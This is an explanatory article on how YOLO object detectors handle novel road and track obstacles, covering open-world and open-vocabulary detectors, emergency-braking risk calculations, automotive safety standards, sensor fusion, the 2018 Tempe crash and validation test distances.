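Wan and colleagues built YOLOOC, an open-world detector based on YOLOv5, and trained it without any examples of unknown objects. It relies on label smoothing. Ordinary training gives the correct class a target of 1, which a sigmoid approaches only as the logit grows without limit. YOLOOC lowers this target to 0.95 and raises the target for the other classes from 0 to 0.05. Raising the correct class's logit past 2.9 then increases the loss, so training does less to push the weight on each feature to a very large value.

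This should affect novel objects more than known ones. Suppose that a dog's features add 9 to a constant of −3, for a logit of 6, and that a fox has two thirds of those features. After smoothing, the dog's logit falls to 2.9, so its features now add only 5.9:

| Animal | "Dog" score, ordinary training | "Dog" score, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Fox | 0.95 | 0.72 |

At run time, YOLOOC first discards candidates with low objectness. It then labels a remaining candidate "unknown" if its highest class score is below 0.2. This rule catches only objects that pass the objectness filter but score low for every class, so the fox in the example would still be labelled a dog.

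The published procedure reports an object as unknown only if its class score is below 0.2 and above the confidence threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.25, no score can meet both conditions, so the detector would never report an unknown object. The method therefore needs a much lower confidence threshold.

Wan and colleagues taught the detector COCO classes in stages and measured recall on the classes it had not yet learned. They compared it with ORE, an open-world detector based on Faster R-CNN, and OW-DETR, which uses a transformer:

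| Known classes | ORE | OW-DETR | YOLOOC (largest size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 37 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 54 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 6.1% |

YOLOOC matched or beat the others, but it still failed to report about 95% of the unknown objects as unknown. On known classes, its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 40.5 after the first stage, compared with 45.6 for OW-DETR. Wan and colleagues suggest that the lower score is partly because they trained from random weights, while the other two started from pretrained ones.

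Label smoothing does seem to help. With 18 known classes, an ordinary small YOLOv5 with the 0.2 limit had a recall of 1.5%, and smoothing raised it to 2.9%. But a separate test on Pascal VOC casts doubt on the explanation that smoothing mainly stops the detector from labelling novel objects as known classes. If that were so, smoothing should have reduced the drop in mAP when images of novel objects were added. Wan and colleagues found that the small model's mAP fell by 8.6 points without smoothing and by 9.7 with it, and that smoothing made the drop larger for four of the five model sizes.

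Wan and colleagues found that the detector made far fewer predictions on images of novel objects than on the same number of images of known ones. This is the main obstacle, and changing the class scores can't remove it. YOLOOC only relabels boxes the detector has already predicted, so, like an OoD filter, it can't add the missing ones. It should run about as fast as YOLOv5, since it adds only a comparison for each candidate, but Wan and colleagues give no timings.

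The method would be harder to use on YOLO26, which has no objectness score. An object would have to count as "unknown" when its class score fell between two thresholds, such as 0.10 and 0.25, but half-hidden pedestrians and false alarms on shadows also score in that range.

### Naming classes at run time

An open-vocabulary detector avoids a fixed class list by comparing the image with words. YOLO-World converts each class name into a vector with CLIP's text encoder and mixes these vectors into the neck of a YOLO network. YOLOE-26, the variant that Jocher and colleagues built on YOLO26, makes the comparison in the head. For every location, it computes a vector z instead of a fixed set of class scores. For every prompt, a text encoder supplies a vector w of the same length. The logit for that prompt at that location is

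logit = e^τ × (z · w) + b

The product z · w is large when the two vectors match. Training adjusts τ and b from initial values of −1 and −10. A sigmoid turns the logit into a class score, as in a standard YOLO.

Suppose that τ and b still have their starting values and that the location on a deer matches "deer" with a product of 28, "horse" with 25 and "person" with 12. The logits are then 0.3, −0.8 and −5.6. What the detector reports at a threshold of 0.25 depends on what the user typed:

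| Prompts | Report for the deer |
|---|---|
| person | nothing |
| person, horse | "horse", 0.31 |
| person, horse, deer | "deer", 0.57 |

The network computes the same vector for the deer in all three cases. If nobody typed "deer", the detector misses the deer or gives it the wrong name, just as a detector with a fixed list would. A text prompt therefore helps only with objects that somebody thought of in advance. It is still useful, because adding a name takes seconds and needs no training images. The railway company could add "cow" or "fallen tree" on the day somebody reports one.

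Broad words such as "obstacle" work as prompts for novel objects only if the training captions linked such words to the right things. YOLO-World missed 63% of the lost cargo at one test site when given a prompt of this kind.

Some objects are also hard to describe. Jocher and colleagues mention new kinds of industrial defect and closely related biological specimens. For these, YOLOE-26 accepts an example image with the object marked, and a small extra module turns the marked area into a prompt vector. This table shows accuracy on LVIS, with NMS, and the number of arithmetic operations per image:

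| Model | Text prompts (AP) | Example images (AP) | Billion operations | Billion operations, same-size YOLO26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOE-26n | 24.7 | 21.9 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| YOLOE-26s | 30.8 | 28.6 | 21.9 | 20.7 |
| YOLOE-26m | 35.4 | 33.9 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| YOLOE-26l | 37.8 | 36.3 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| YOLOE-26x | 40.6 | 38.5 | 197.7 | 193.9 |

Text prompts gave better results overall, but example images did better on rare categories for the three middle model sizes. YOLOE-26l, for example, scored 37.6 on rare categories with example images and 35.1 with text prompts. The large version of YOLO-World, which has almost twice as many weights as YOLOE-26l, scored 35.5 with text prompts.

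The open vocabulary adds between 2% and 13% to the computation, so YOLOE-26 should run almost as fast as YOLO26, but the published latencies cover only YOLO26. A long list of prompts takes extra time because the network compares every location with every prompt. The text encoder runs only once for each list, so it doesn't slow the detector down in operation.

In the standard LVIS test, the detector receives the names of all the categories it has to find. These accuracy figures therefore measure how well it finds named rare objects, not its recall on unknown objects.

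### Detecting objects without a prompt

YOLOE-26 also has a prompt-free mode that uses a built-in vocabulary and needs no language model at run time. Its head first selects regions likely to contain an object of any kind, then assigns the best-matching name to each. A list like the 4,585 classes that Jocher and colleagues used for relabelling covers far more of what can lie on a road than COCO's 80 classes.

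A car often needs only a roughly correct name for an object. If the detector labels a deer "elk" or a mattress "sofa", the car should respond as it would to the correct label. A developer could sort the detector's vocabulary once into things to stop for, slow down for or ignore, and then use those groups to decide how the car responds to each box in the lane.

But the vocabulary is still a fixed list, and an object outside it gets the nearest name or none. The largest model was also less accurate without prompts, scoring 31.1 on LVIS compared with 40.6 when it received the category names as text. Jocher and colleagues did not test it on road obstacles, so its recall on a loose tyre or a wooden pallet is unknown. A detector that looks for everything will also report drain covers, road markings and leaves, and each of these can become a false alarm if the rules for judging objects in the lane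 are too simple.

YOLO-UniOW (December 2024) combines prompts with an explicit "unknown" label. It learns a vector for each named class and a "wildcard" vector for objects that match none of them. The detector can then draw a box around a deer when nobody has typed "deer", and the user can add the name later without retraining. This is closer to what a vehicle needs than a longer list of classes or no detection at all. But the detector learns what unnamed objects look like from its training images, so the wildcard is most likely to fail on objects unlike anything in those images.

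### Labelling look-alikes instead of suppressing them

Unlabelled pictures of horses can train a detector to ignore horses. A developer could use the same pictures to train it to report them, by drawing boxes around the horses and adding a class such as "large animal". Labelling 100 pictures takes perhaps an hour. COCO already contains labelled horses, cows and sheep that the developer could use for a driving detector.

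The original training images take more work, because somebody has to find and label any large animals among tens of thousands of driving scenes.

On 2 December 2026, Ultralytics (2026) launched a vision-language model for this kind of labelling. Users describe an object in words, the model draws boxes on their images, and they can check the boxes and train a YOLO detector on the result. In its press release, the company claims that the model is up to 12 times faster than leading general-purpose AI models, and that labelling 1,000 images by hand can take half a day. The release includes no accuracy figures for unusual objects.

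If the model works well, training the detector to report large animals takes little more work than training it to ignore them. But the model makes errors, and any horse it fails to label still counts as background in training. A person therefore has to check a sample of the images in which the model found nothing, as well as the boxes it drew. The model finds only the objects that the developer describes. If the developer asks for horses and cattle, a mattress in the same images stays unlabelled, and training continues to teach the detector to ignore it.

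## What a safety argument for such a detector needs

A YOLO detector still makes some errors on novel objects after filtering and retraining. To put it on a vehicle, a developer therefore has to show that these errors rarely injure anyone. How often they do depends on how the vehicle responds to a bounding box and on what else can stop it when the detector misses an object.

### An emergency brake with a second network

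Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, worked through this step for a simulated car with one camera. The car either makes an emergency stop or does nothing. It runs YOLOv7-tiny, a small YOLO model, alongside an OoD detector that examines the whole image, and it brakes if either network raises an alarm. Two events are hazardous:

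- E0: an obstacle is present and the car does nothing.
- E1: no obstacle is present and the car brakes.

The risk is the sum of their probabilities, weighted by severity:

risk = 3 × P(E0) + 1 × P(E1)

E0 has the higher weight because it can lead to a head-on collision, while E1 can cause another vehicle to hit the car from behind.

Detector errors are usually counts of boxes. Yuhas and Easwaran count images instead, because a single box is enough to trigger the brake:

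false-positive rate = images without an obstacle in which YOLO reports one / all images

false-negative rate = images with an obstacle in which YOLO reports nothing / all images

Suppose YOLO reports something in 30 of 1,000 images without an obstacle and reports nothing in 50 of 1,000 images with one. The false-alarm rate is 3% and the miss rate is 5%. With misses weighted three times as heavily as false alarms, the risk for YOLO alone is 3 × 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.18. A false box in an image with a real obstacle adds nothing to the risk, because the car should stop anyway.

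Both networks share the graphics processor of a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots, and have 250 milliseconds per image. A result that arrives later is treated as missing. Without the OoD detector, E0 occurs whenever YOLO misses the obstacle or runs late. With the detector, E0 occurs only if both networks fail in one of these ways. But E1 becomes more likely, because either network can raise a false alarm.

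The two networks have to be tuned together, because a larger input image makes one of them more accurate but leaves less time for the other. The search therefore varies both input sizes and the type of OoD detector. It uses Bayesian optimization, which picks each new combination to train from the results so far. For every trained pair, the software tries all thresholds, which needs no retraining, and it rejects any pair that keeps the processor busier than YOLO alone did. These were the best settings:

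| | YOLO alone, 4 images/s | Both, 4 images/s | Both, 3 images/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO input (pixels) | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| YOLO confidence threshold | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| OoD detector input (pixels) | – | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Processor use | 93% | 92% | 66% |
| Risk | 0.634 | 0.210 | 0.274 |

At five images per second, no combination met the limits. The abstract reports a 42.3% improvement, which is the absolute difference between 0.634 and 0.210. In relative terms, the risk fell by 67%.

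The remaining risk of 0.210 is high. More than half of it comes from E1, so the car brakes needlessly in somewhere between 11% and 21% of images. How good this score is also depends on how many images contain an obstacle. A car that braked in every image would never cause E0, and its risk would equal the share of images without an obstacle. If that share were 21%, constant braking would score as well as the detector.

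The unfamiliar images in this study showed heavy rain, which was missing from the training data, so the result doesn't show that the OoD detector would react to a deer. Yuhas and Easwaran also warn that the calculated risk is invalid if the test data lacks the mix of rare situations found on real roads.

### When a wrong name is harmless

This brake does not use class names, so it also stops the car for a deer labelled "horse". If YOLO draws no box around the deer and there is no other obstacle, the car drives on unless the second network happens to react.

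Scoring each image as a whole, however, hides some dangerous misses. If an image shows a pedestrian and a car parked outside the lane, a box around the parked car alone counts as a success. A real vehicle would ignore the parked car and hit the pedestrian.

The list of true obstacles also contains only vehicles and pedestrians. If a pallet is the only thing in the lane, the list for that image is empty, so braking for the pallet would count as E1. To include novel objects, a developer would have to define an obstacle as anything the car must not hit.

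### What the standards ask

The ISO 26262 series, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. A detector that misses a mattress because it has no class for one is not faulty in this sense. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, including those caused by a system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly. It names machine learning as an area where such hazards matter.

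The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The manufacturer has to explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios. For unknown ones, it has to show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The manufacturer also has to monitor the vehicles after they go on sale.

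An object is "novel" here if it is missing from the detector's class list, but it is an "unknown" hazard only if the developers don't know about it. A deer is novel to a COCO detector, but engineers know that deer cross roads, so a deer in the lane is a known hazard and needs its own test. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of unknown hazards. That classification is too lenient if it lets a developer skip the deer test.

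#### How many kilometres

ISO 21448 includes a worked example for an emergency brake, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out in detail. The hazard is braking without cause, and the limit is that the brake may not do this more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles in a country travel M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is

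B = M/A

With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. The example assumes that unjustified stops are independent and equally likely on every kilometre, so they follow a Poisson distribution. If they happened once per B kilometres on average, the chance of driving d kilometres without one would be e^(−d/B), which falls to 5% when d is about three times B. The manufacturer would therefore have to drive about 6 million kilometres without an unjustified stop to claim with 95% confidence that the brake meets the limit.

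That example covers the consequences of hallucinated detections. Missed obstacles are a separate hazard and need a separate limit, which is likely to be much stricter in a car without a driver. If the limit were one serious collision per 100 million kilometres, the same calculation would give a test distance of 300 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues consider test distances derived this way infeasible at higher levels of automation. They reviewed methods for reducing the distance and found none that could fully replace road testing.

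There is also disagreement about how to set the limits. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) calls this one of the standard's main problems, and argues that the standard's advice on evaluating risk could be seen as a step back from ISO 26262. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, so two manufacturers can reach their conclusions using quite different methods.

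#### What counts as fully labelled

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components and their data. It treats a dataset much like a vehicle part, with its own safety analysis, requirements, verification, validation and maintenance. It sets no general pass mark, so each project has to construct its own safety argument. ISO explains that the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk.

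*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies this approach to a requirement for 10,000 fully annotated images. Reviewers check that the requirement is unambiguous and traces back to a requirement on the AI system, and that 10,000 images are enough to represent the operating area. If tests reveal gaps, such as hazardous shadows, engineers can add simulated scenes to the test set.

The term "fully annotated" is ambiguous for a YOLO detector, because a dataset can have a box around every member of its 80 classes and none around cones or pallets. It would be more useful to require annotators to mark everything in the lane taller than, say, 15 centimetres. Developers could then give the objects outside the 80 classes a class of their own, or at least exclude them from the loss so that they don't count as background.

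ISO lists both documents as due for revision. The EU AI Act currently adds little for vehicles because it leaves cars, trains and aircraft largely to their own product laws. Its postponed duties for high-risk AI therefore do not apply directly to an onboard detector, but they can apply to a detector used as a safety component in road traffic management.

### Sensors without a class list

Several kinds of sensor can detect an obstacle without identifying it. Lidar software can group points into objects without a class list, as it did for CODA, but this works less well for small or distant objects. If the laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. A deer one metre tall reflects five or six rows of points at that distance, but a pallet 15 centimetres high may reflect only one row or none.

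A stereo camera compares two images taken side by side. An object's position shifts between them by

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between the cameras / distance to the object

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 centimetres apart, mounted 1.4 metres above the road. The pallet at 50 metres shifts by 6.0 pixels. The line of sight just over its top edge meets the road at 56 metres, where the shift is 5.4 pixels. The software has to detect the pallet from a difference of about 0.6 pixels, which is possible on a well-textured surface but difficult on a plain one.

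Radar works in darkness and fog and measures speed directly. However, wood and plastic reflect it weakly, and radar software often discounts stationary echoes because bridges and drain covers produce them too.

Free-space estimation uses a camera and a network that marks which parts of the image are drivable road. Anything else in the lane counts as an obstacle. The network needs no list of objects, but it has learned from examples what a road looks like, so it may mark a grey sheet of plywood as road. If it uses the same camera as YOLO, glare or dirt on the lens can disable both at once.

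Like an "unknown" label, a detection from any of these sensors doesn't show whether the object is dangerous.

#### Adding up two sensors

Suppose a car meets 100 novel obstacles per million kilometres and its camera detector misses 40 of them. Its lidar missed 5% of obstacles in separate tests. If the two sensors fail independently, both miss 40 × 0.05 = 2 obstacles per million kilometres.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an object that is low, dark and far away is hard for both sensors to detect. If the lidar misses 25% of the obstacles that the camera misses, there are 10 joint misses per million kilometres, five times as many as under independence. The lidar would then miss at least 10% of all novel obstacles, so the separate tests that gave 5% must have used easier obstacles. Even if the 5% rate holds on the road, there could be anywhere from zero to five joint misses per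 million kilometres, depending on how much the two sets of misses overlap.

The developer has to record the same obstacles with the camera and the lidar at the same time and count how often both miss one, because separate tests of each sensor can't provide this number. The count covers only detection, and a second sensor prevents a collision only if the software brakes for what the sensor finds.

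### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and there is no indication that its software used YOLO.

The car was travelling at about 70 km/h when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians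 who cross away from a crosswalk.

The system did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. The car hit her at about 63 km/h. With half a second of delay and braking at 8 m/s², it would have needed about 34 metres to stop, so it could have avoided her if it had started to respond about 1.7 seconds before the impact.

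The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also criticized Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. The relevant finding for detector design is that the sensors registered the pedestrian in time, but software that depended on her class made poor use of that information. A tracker that kept the same motion history under every label could have predicted that the pedestrian would enter the lane. An "unknown" label from a YOLO-based system would not help either if the planner assumed that unknown objects stand still.

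### Evidence for deployment

Engineers usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how each component gets its own safety requirements, derived from the hazards it could contribute to. For a YOLO detector, one of the first decisions is whether it is responsible for stopping the vehicle in front of anything solid or only for recognizing people and vehicles early.

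The railway company from the earlier example has a relatively easy case to make. At 5 km/h, with half a second of delay and gentle braking at 1 m/s², its track machine stops within two metres. A short-range lidar or a contact bumper could be responsible for stopping it. The YOLO detector would then only need to recognize workers early enough to sound a horn, and missing a cow would not violate its requirement.

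#### A limited operating area

Restricting where a vehicle operates means it meets novel objects less often, but the detector still hasn't learned those objects. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the operating area for which the developer claims safety from the part of it that the model has learned. A rare traffic sign with too few training images is in the claimed area but not in the learned part. For the track machine, the same is true of a cow that has broken through a fence.

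The vehicle also needs to recognize when it has left its area. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor for this on YOLOv5. The monitor measures how far the detector's internal features for an image lie from those for the training data. Detection accuracy generally fell as the distance grew, and unrelated pictures of animals stood out clearly. The road scenes all came from a simulator, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would respond to an animal on a real road.

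#### Tests of both failures

The test report should give separate counts of hallucinated detections, missed novel objects and joint misses, in which the camera and the lidar both miss the same object. Suppose the developer wants to show that joint misses occur for fewer than 2% of novel obstacles. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of no joint miss in n independent obstacles would be 0.98^n, which falls below 5% at n = 149. About 150 varied obstacles without a joint miss would therefore support the claim with 95% confidence, but a single joint miss would mean that a larger test is needed.

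If an obstacle appears about once every 10,000 kilometres, a team would have to drive about 1.5 million kilometres on public roads to encounter 150 of them. The team could set out the same number on a closed track in a few weeks.

Zimmermann and Holzbach argue that test-set accuracy alone cannot provide the evidence expected at Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest level in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. The system also has to detect and control unsafe behaviour while it runs.

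#### Field monitoring

Suppose the developer then puts 100 cars on the road, each driving 20,000 kilometres a year. Under the assumptions above, the cars encounter 200 novel obstacles a year, and the camera misses 80 of them. Most of these misses appear in the logs as lidar objects without a camera box.

The log omits cases where both sensors miss the object. If the sensors fail independently, this happens in four of the camera's 80 misses a year, and the log contains the other 76. If the lidar misses a quarter of what the camera misses, it happens in 20, and the log contains 60. The log therefore shows fewer camera misses when the sensors fail together more often, so the developer also needs other evidence, such as damage reports or a sample of video that people have watched in full.

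Someone also has to act on what the monitoring finds. Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that defines how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the cause. If the cars start missing a new type of road barrier, for example, the immediate response might be to lower their speed near roadworks until an update is ready.

#### Controlled retraining

Retraining produces a different detector, and some of the old test results may no longer apply to it. The operating-phase activities covered by ISO/PAS 8800 include retraining, renewed validation, renewed approval and redeployment. A total score is too coarse for comparing the old and new versions. If the new version finds ten more trailers but no longer finds five kinds of animal, recall may rise while the car becomes more dangerous on country roads. The developer should compare the versions on each obstacle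 and investigate every one that the old version detected but the new one misses. Running the new version in parallel for a while, without control of the brakes, gives further evidence at little risk.

Retraining also uses up test material. After training the detector on pictures of the new barrier, the developer can still use the barrier to check that the correction worked. But it is no longer a novel object, so the test set for novel objects needs another object in its place.

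### Can anyone test for rare objects?

One objection is that all this evidence concerns objects somebody has already thought of or encountered. A developer chose the 150 obstacles on the test track from what they could imagine and what a nearby hardware store sold. Tests with these obstacles support a claim about obstacles chosen that way, but the car will also meet other kinds.

Road data can at least indicate how incomplete the sample is. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next object belongs to a kind not yet seen is roughly

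number of kinds seen exactly once / number of objects seen

If a fleet has recorded 150 novel obstacles, and 45 of them were each the only one of its kind, about 30% of future obstacles will be of kinds the fleet has never recorded. This estimate depends on how finely the developer divides obstacles into kinds, and on the fleet having detected the obstacles it encountered. But 30% would be a strong reason not to rely on the detector's record with familiar kinds.

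More driving reduces that share slowly, and retraining can invalidate part of the evidence. If the limit is one harmful joint miss per 10 million kilometres, the fleet of 100 cars would need 15 years to complete 30 million kilometres without one, and its software would have to stay essentially the same throughout. Simulation is faster, but its designers have to think of the objects to include, and a simulated mattress may not affect a detector the way a real one does.

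The objection is very hard to answer if the claim is that a YOLO detector will report unfamiliar objects. The detector's response depends on thousands of learned features, so success with 150 obstacles gives little assurance about one that looks different. The objection is weaker against a claim about the whole vehicle, such as "the car stops for any solid object in its lane taller than 20 centimetres". Whether a lidar registers an object depends mainly on size, shape, reflectivity, distance and weather. Engineers can vary each of these systematically, and a new kind of object will often fall within the range they have tested.

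The developer can also use the results to set a speed limit. Suppose the lidar reliably registers such objects at 25 metres, including dark ones in rain. With half a second of delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car can stop within that distance from speeds of up to 59 km/h. If the reliable distance is only 12 metres, the limit is about 37 km/h. The lidar might still miss a thin chain across a driveway at either speed, so the developer would have to test chains separately or keep the car away from places that use them.
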